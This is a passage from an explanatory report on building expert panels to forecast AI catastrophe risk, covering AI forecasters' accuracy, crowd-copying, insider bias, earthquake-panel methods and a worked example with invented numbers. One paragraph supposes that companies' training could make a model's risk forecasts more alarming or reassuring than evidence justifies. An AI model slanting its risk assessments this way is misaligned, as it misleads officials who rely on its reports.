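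McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how much a person expects to revise a forecast after learning the answer. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 3%, and would raise that to 9% if a certain event happened and lower it to 1.5% if it didn't. If the event has a 20% chance of happening, the forecast would move by 2.4 percentage points on average. An event that would raise the forecast to 50% but has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening would move it by only 0.09 points on average.

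They compared 13 of their interview questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This comparison used only eight people, all superforecasters who were fairly sceptical of the risk, so the exact ratio means little. But the difference is plausible, because popular questions tend to be about events that are interesting in themselves.

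The highest-scoring question resolving by 2030 asked whether AI systems would deprive many people in a country of basic freedoms or property, for example by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, so most of the uncertainty about extinction would remain after 2030, whatever the answer. Similarly, the best near-term questions in the adversarial collaboration would close only a small part of the gap between the two sides.

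The questions are also awkward tests of skill. Many concern rare warning signs, so a "no" outcome would barely separate good forecasters from bad ones. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether AI systems were aligned (pursuing the goals people intend). An organiser who chose seed questions from one group's list could therefore favour that group unintentionally.

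Conditional trees could be more useful for checking consistency. Someone who says in advance that a particular event would raise their forecast from 3% to 9% should make roughly that change if the event happens and nothing else important does. If the forecast stays at 3%, the organiser learns something about that person's reasoning without waiting for 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as their questions start to resolve in 2030. But consistent people can still be wrong about the risk, because a value of information measures only how much they expect to change their minds.

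### AI forecasters as a third group

AI systems have no salary or shares to protect, so their forecasts are an attractive reference point when insiders and outsiders disagree. They have also become accurate very quickly. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of AI systems on ForecastBench, which compares the two groups' forecasts of real events. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

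Results from Metaculus are similar. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. The choice of bots still mattered, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

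Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, so the benchmark compares new AI systems with an old record of people who normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this argument, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a limitation. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because its professionals and bots competed in the same season.

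### Do AI forecasters echo people?

A more serious concern for AI risk is that these systems may depend on human forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and participants see the crowd's current probability. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the crowd probabilities it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than they would have by submitting the crowd's probability unchanged. After adjusting for the number of entries, none did clearly better. The two that came closest were the superforecasters, who also saw the crowd's probability, and a system from Cassi AI.

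As Dominus points out, a forecast's resemblance to a market price does not prove that it was copied. The scores of the benchmark's own basic models are more revealing. On an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models had no search tools, so the best systems may rely on the crowd much less. But for extinction there is no market price with a good track record, so an AI system has to rely on its own reasoning or on what people have written.

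The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI models to forecast catastrophes. Each week several leading models search the web, read sources and estimate the chance of various disasters. AIRO publishes the median of four models' estimates. The table compares its September 2026 forecasts with those LEAP's experts gave a few months earlier on a similar question. A catastrophe again means the death of at least 10% of humanity.

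| AI-caused catastrophe by | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AIRO, like the chatbots Kauk surveyed, is not an independent panel, because its models learned about AI risk from human writing and can look up earlier surveys. Its figure for 2100 is almost the same as the 12% that the XPT's AI specialists gave in 2022. This could be a coincidence, and the models did not simply repeat LEAP's lower figures, which were already public.

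The models are not entirely independent of the companies' interests either, since two of the four come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. These companies decide how their models discuss AI risk, and training could make a model more alarming or more reassuring than the evidence justifies. Forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Training might explain this fivefold difference, but so might differences in ability or in the sources each model read. Whatever the cause, an organiser's choice of one model would matter as much as the choice of one group of humans.

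AI systems' skill may also not carry over to other kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Specialists thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions. This is a reason for caution about AIRO's conditional forecasts, in which the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by 42% if AI capabilities in six months reach the top of each model's expected range (its 75th percentile).

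An AI system can forecast elections and prices as well as superforecasters do and still underestimate AI progress, which has also been humans' main error about AI. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. By Todd's count, AI solved one in September.

One advantage of AI systems is that researchers can test them on thousands of questions at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study AI systems' causal forecasts. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times. In 10,000 replays, a collapse with a 3% chance would happen about 300 times and one with a 0.4% chance about 40 times, so researchers could easily tell which forecast was right. This could identify which systems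 judge rare events well in the game, but researchers would still have to assume that the skill carries over to the real world.

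## How should a panel on AI risk be built, weighted and reported?

A panel can use what lab staff know without letting them decide how much their own forecasts count. Its organiser should choose the groups, the weights and the formula for combining forecasts before seeing any answers, and publish each group's forecasts alongside any combined figure. In the invented example below, weighting three groups equally gives a risk of catastrophe of 5.7% or 3.7%, depending only on the formula. An official who would act at 5% would therefore act on the first figure but not the second.

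### Whom to trust

The case for favouring superforecasters rests on their record of accuracy. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Luisa Rodriguez interviews Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. Rodriguez had expected to trust superforecasters more because they are used to thinking in probabilities. But their estimates in the XPT were lower than Rodriguez's own on some risks, which made Rodriguez want to give the experts more weight. Rodriguez was right to be suspicious of this reaction, because anyone who chooses weights after seeing the forecasts can end up choosing the ones that produce the answer they already favoured.

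The case for favouring domain experts is that AI may be changing too fast for anyone else to follow. Karger pointed out that superforecasters earned their record on geopolitical questions in ordinary times, so people at the frontier of the research might be better at judging a sharp break with the past. LEAP's organisers avoid choosing between kinds of expert by giving their four expert groups equal weight, and they report superforecasters separately.

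Karger would rather not combine the two groups' forecasts. A weighted average implies that the truth lies between them, and Karger sees no good evidence that it does. Both groups' figures could be too high if people cannot tell a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk. Both samples may also be skewed, with the experts who took part less worried than their peers and the superforecasters more worried than theirs. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join a long tournament, and three superforecasters told Karger they declined because they thought the experts were wrong.

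Karger advises repeating the analysis with each group's number. If a policy looks worthwhile at both 0.3% and 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter, but if it looks worthwhile only at 3%, the official should be less confident in it. This comparison can show whether the choice of group matters, but not which group to use. Rodriguez replied that people sometimes have to pick a number, and mentioned economist Matt Clancy's study of the returns to science, in which the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

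### The shortage of people who know both subjects

The weights could also change from question to question, so that each group counts most on the questions it knows most about, but the right people are hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. Participants said that specialists in a risk such as cyberattacks are scarce, and that those who also understand AI development are scarcer still. They thought a forecaster needs both kinds of knowledge to give a meaningful estimate.

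Some participants saw superforecasters as a partial substitute. Others doubted that a generalist could judge highly technical questions, such as how much an AI model would help with one step of a cyberattack. Nobody at the workshop tested this or counted how many people have both kinds of knowledge. Jackson and colleagues expect more specialists to learn how AI works in practice.

For now, a panel that admitted only people with both kinds of knowledge would be very small, and many of its members might work on safety at AI companies. An organiser could instead form mixed teams, for example by pairing a specialist in epidemics with someone who tests AI models. Earthquake researchers have used mixed teams. The main risk is that one strong personality dominates the team, so each member should also record a private forecast.

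### The earthquake expert who moved the average

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake risk at nuclear power plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covering 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, did the other. The two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, and nobody fully explained why.

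One cause seems to have been a single expert on Livermore's panel, known in the records only as AE5. AE5's model of how shaking weakens with distance from an earthquake had most influence on the results for sites built on rock. The US Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) describes how a working group corrected the two studies' results. The group used Livermore's figures without AE5 because these agreed better with new Livermore results for Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. But the comparison doesn't isolate AE5's effect, because by then AE5 had changed the model and other experts had revised their estimates.

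The studies' sponsors set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. Its 1997 guidance, *Recommendations for PSHA*, covers probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. The committee warned that one extreme forecast can overwhelm all the others in an equally weighted average, and said this had happened in some studies. The result could be an estimate that nobody, including the person with the extreme view, thought representative of the field.

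### Separating advocates from evaluators

The committee's main remedy was to separate roles. Proponents explain and defend a particular model. Evaluators hear all the proponents, examine the data and decide how much weight each model deserves. A small team runs the discussion, combines the evaluators' judgements and takes responsibility for the result. People can change roles during a study, so a scientist can present a model and later weigh it against its rivals.

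The evaluators first give their own estimates, then estimate what the whole field would conclude if everyone in it had seen the same evidence. An expert can therefore defend a low estimate while acknowledging that most colleagues would give a higher one.

The second answer also gives the team a way to handle extreme views. *Recommendations for PSHA* describes an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on a standard scale could occur throughout the northwestern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give this view a weight of one-fifth, but the committee would give it one-hundredth if only one in a hundred specialists shared it.

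The rule could have a large effect on estimates of AI risk. Suppose nine of ten panelists put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the tenth says 90%. The plain average is 9.9%. If only 1% of the field agrees with the tenth person, the rule lowers the estimate to 1.9%. However, the committee meant the rule only for views that are both far from everyone else's and unsupported by good data or reasoning. People who disagree about AI risk also disagree about what counts as good reasoning, so the second condition would be hard to apply fairly. A minority view can also be right. For example, most of LEAP's panel greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on FrontierMath.

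A more basic limit is that the approach aims to represent what an informed field would think, which may differ from the truth. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) notes that the committee offered no way to measure whether a study had achieved even that aim. The NRC's later guidance also states that no numerical test exists and relies on independent reviewers to confirm that the team followed the process. Earthquake practice therefore shows how to make a panel's weights easier to defend, but it doesn't prove that the resulting forecasts are more accurate.

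### What role should lab staff have?

The 1997 guidance says that people with a motive to distort their judgement should act as proponents, because their arguments can still be useful. Under a strict reading, lab staff would present test results, explain their company's safeguards and answer questions, but their forecasts would not count.

Excluding company employees' forecasts is probably too strict for an AI panel. Earthquake evaluators can examine the data behind a proponent's model, but AI companies keep many of their results secret, so the panel would lose evidence it can't get elsewhere. A better arrangement is to count employees' forecasts on the subjects they know and have people with no stake in the companies set the weights.

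Outsiders can be advocates just as lab staff can, because they may be committed to positions they have taken in public. The organisers of an earthquake study for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, dealt with advocacy by judging experts on their conduct. They could remove an expert who promoted one theory to the exclusion of all others, failed to do the work or disrupted meetings. An AI panel could apply the same rules to all its members.

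Some of the companies' evidence could reach evaluators through a neutral body. Participants in the 2026 workshop pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was created because companies were reluctant to share safety data directly with regulators. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have fixed it. They thought that developers could build the basic risk models for others to check, but that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. By the same reasoning, the panel's organiser should not take money from the companies whose staff it recruits.

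### A design for one question

Suppose an official wants to know the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2035, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Murray and colleagues cite a simple formula for problems of this kind. It multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance of harm if someone does. The version here also covers AI systems that cause harm without anyone intending it, and treats safeguards as a separate step:

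*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(capability) × *P*(deployment) × *P*(safeguards fail) × *P*(catastrophic harm).

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, which matters because the steps are related. For example, an AI system able to plan a major attack would probably also be good at avoiding detection. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat such factors as independent, which is rarely justified. They also recommend keeping models small, since ten factors have 45 possible pairwise relationships, compared with six for four steps.

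The table gives invented forecasts. The academics come from a different field at each step, and the superforecasters answer every step.

| Step | What has to happen | Specialists best placed to judge | Insiders | Academics | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system becomes able to cause a catastrophe, alone or with human help | Lab staff and AI researchers | 80% | 50% | 40% |
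| Deployment | The system runs where it, or people using it, could do so | Lab staff and policy researchers | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| Safeguards | A harmful action gets past company and government protections | Security researchers and lab safety staff | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Harm | The damage kills more than 10% of humanity | Specialists in epidemics, infrastructure and war | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| All four steps | | | 12% | 4% | 1% |

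The insiders' total is 12 times the superforecasters', and most of that gap comes from the fourth and last step, where their estimates differ fivefold. The optimists and pessimists on LEAP's panel also differed mainly over this step. Lab staff have little special knowledge of how epidemics spread or how societies recover from blackouts, so there is a good case for counting their estimates on the first three steps but not on the fourth.

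That choice has a large effect. If all three groups count equally at every step, the averages for the four steps are 57%, 68%, 47% and 27%, which multiply to 4.8%. Leaving the insiders out of the last step lowers its average to 15% and the result to 2.7%.

Averaging the groups' totals gives a third answer, 5.7%. This is higher than 4.8% because the insiders gave the highest estimates for both capability and harm, and averaging each step separately ignores that correlation. An analyst averaging step by step can also get exactly 5.7% by giving more weight at each later step to the groups that thought the earlier steps more likely.

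The organiser should also ask each person directly for the overall probability. The four steps may miss some routes to catastrophe, such as many small failures that add up. Jackson and colleagues warn that models built from selected scenarios tend to give a lower bound on the total risk. When someone's direct answer is much higher than the product of their four answers, the organiser can ask which route the steps missed, or whether the person misjudged a step.

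### Rules to fix before anyone answers

The three results in this example are 2.7%, 4.8% and 5.7%, and each follows from a defensible rule. An organiser who saw the forecasts first could choose a rule that put the risk on the preferred side of a 5% threshold. Publishing a short protocol before inviting anyone would prevent this. It might include these rules:

- Each step has 12 insiders, 12 academics and 12 superforecasters, with no more than three insiders from one company. Larger groups would add little, because colleagues tend to make the same errors.
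- Everyone, insider or outsider, declares their interests. A professor who owns shares in a frontier AI company counts as an insider.
- The three groups count equally on capability, deployment and safeguards. Only academics and superforecasters count on harm, but the insiders' answers still appear in the results.
- Panelists follow the IDEA protocol, with private forecasts before and after discussion.
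- The organiser takes the median within each group, then combines the groups with both the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds, without extremizing.
- Panelists can lose their place for their conduct, but not for an extreme forecast.

These numbers are judgements, and another organiser could reasonably choose different ones. Equal weights are a sensible default because nobody has shown that one group forecasts catastrophes better. According to the 1997 earthquake guidance, equal weights suit experts who are about equally credible, have seen the same evidence and together represent their field. An AI panel would only partly meet the second condition, since lab staff will have seen results that others have not.

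Independent reviewers should receive the protocol at the start. The NRC requires reviewers to follow an earthquake study throughout and to write a closing letter on whether the team considered the evidence objectively. On an AI panel, the reviewers could also confirm that nobody changed the weights after the forecasts arrived.

### How much weight would change the decision?

A sensitivity test shows whether the choice of weights affects what the official should do. This one uses the groups' totals of 12%, 4% and 1%. It varies the insiders' weight and splits the rest equally between the academics and superforecasters.

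| Insiders' weight | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| 33% (equal weights) | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 12% | 12% |

The linear pool rises from 2.5% when the insiders have no weight to 12% when they have all of it, and it passes 5% when their weight reaches 26%. The geometric mean of odds passes 5% when their weight reaches about 50%. An organiser who gave the insiders a weight between these two values would have to tell the official that whether the pooled forecast exceeds 5% depends on the formula.

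Reasonable arguments support weights on both sides of that range. In the earlier examples of panels with shared biases, the insiders' best weight was 9% when only they were biased and 52% when the outsiders had an equally large bias of their own. Across those weights and both formulas, the combined risk runs from 2.4% to 7.4%. An official who would act at 2% should therefore act, one who would act only at 8% should not, and one with a threshold of 5% can't get a clear answer from this panel.

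Correcting the insiders' forecast for bias can matter more than changing their weight. If they overstate the log-odds by 1, their forecast of 12% should be 4.8%, and no weight would bring the pooled forecast to 5%. If they understate the log-odds by 1, their forecast should be 27%. The linear pool would then pass 5% with an insider weight of only 10%, and the geometric mean with a weight of 33%.

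An official near the threshold can still begin with cheaper precautions that would be worthwhile even at a risk of 2%, or pay for more evidence on the step the groups disagree on most. In this example, that means studying how disasters grow instead of commissioning another forecast of AI capabilities.

### What to publish

The main table should show each group's median for every step and for the whole question, along with the range covering the middle half of its answers. It should also give the number of people invited, the number who answered and a summary of their interests. Results for individual companies should stay private, because three employees from one company would be easy to identify.

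The panel should report each group's results before any combined figure, and should publish with that figure its weights, its formula and the insider weight at which it crosses common thresholds for action. Leaving out a combined figure would respect Karger's objection, but many readers would probably average the groups themselves without saying how. A second combined figure that excludes insiders would let sceptical readers see how much the result depends on insiders' forecasts.

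The reasons behind the forecasts matter as much as the numbers. Karger says policymakers find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from a group recruited online, and easier to rely on analysts who can explain what drives a risk. The NRC wants enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the calculation. It also tells study teams not to give a small weight to a model they consider indefensible just to appear inclusive. An AI panel that rejects a theory should likewise say so and explain why.

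Some details, such as which step of a biological attack AI makes easiest, could help an attacker. Workshop participants favoured publishing the general findings and sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. The group forecasts in this design contain no such details, so the organiser could publish them in full.

The report should also list the assumptions behind each step and the events that would make the organiser repeat it. Participants generally thought that a fixed schedule was not enough and that important new evidence should also prompt an update. The release of a much more capable model, for example, would be a reason to repeat the capability step within weeks, but the panel could leave its forecasts of harm unchanged unless the model also made a different kind of disaster possible.
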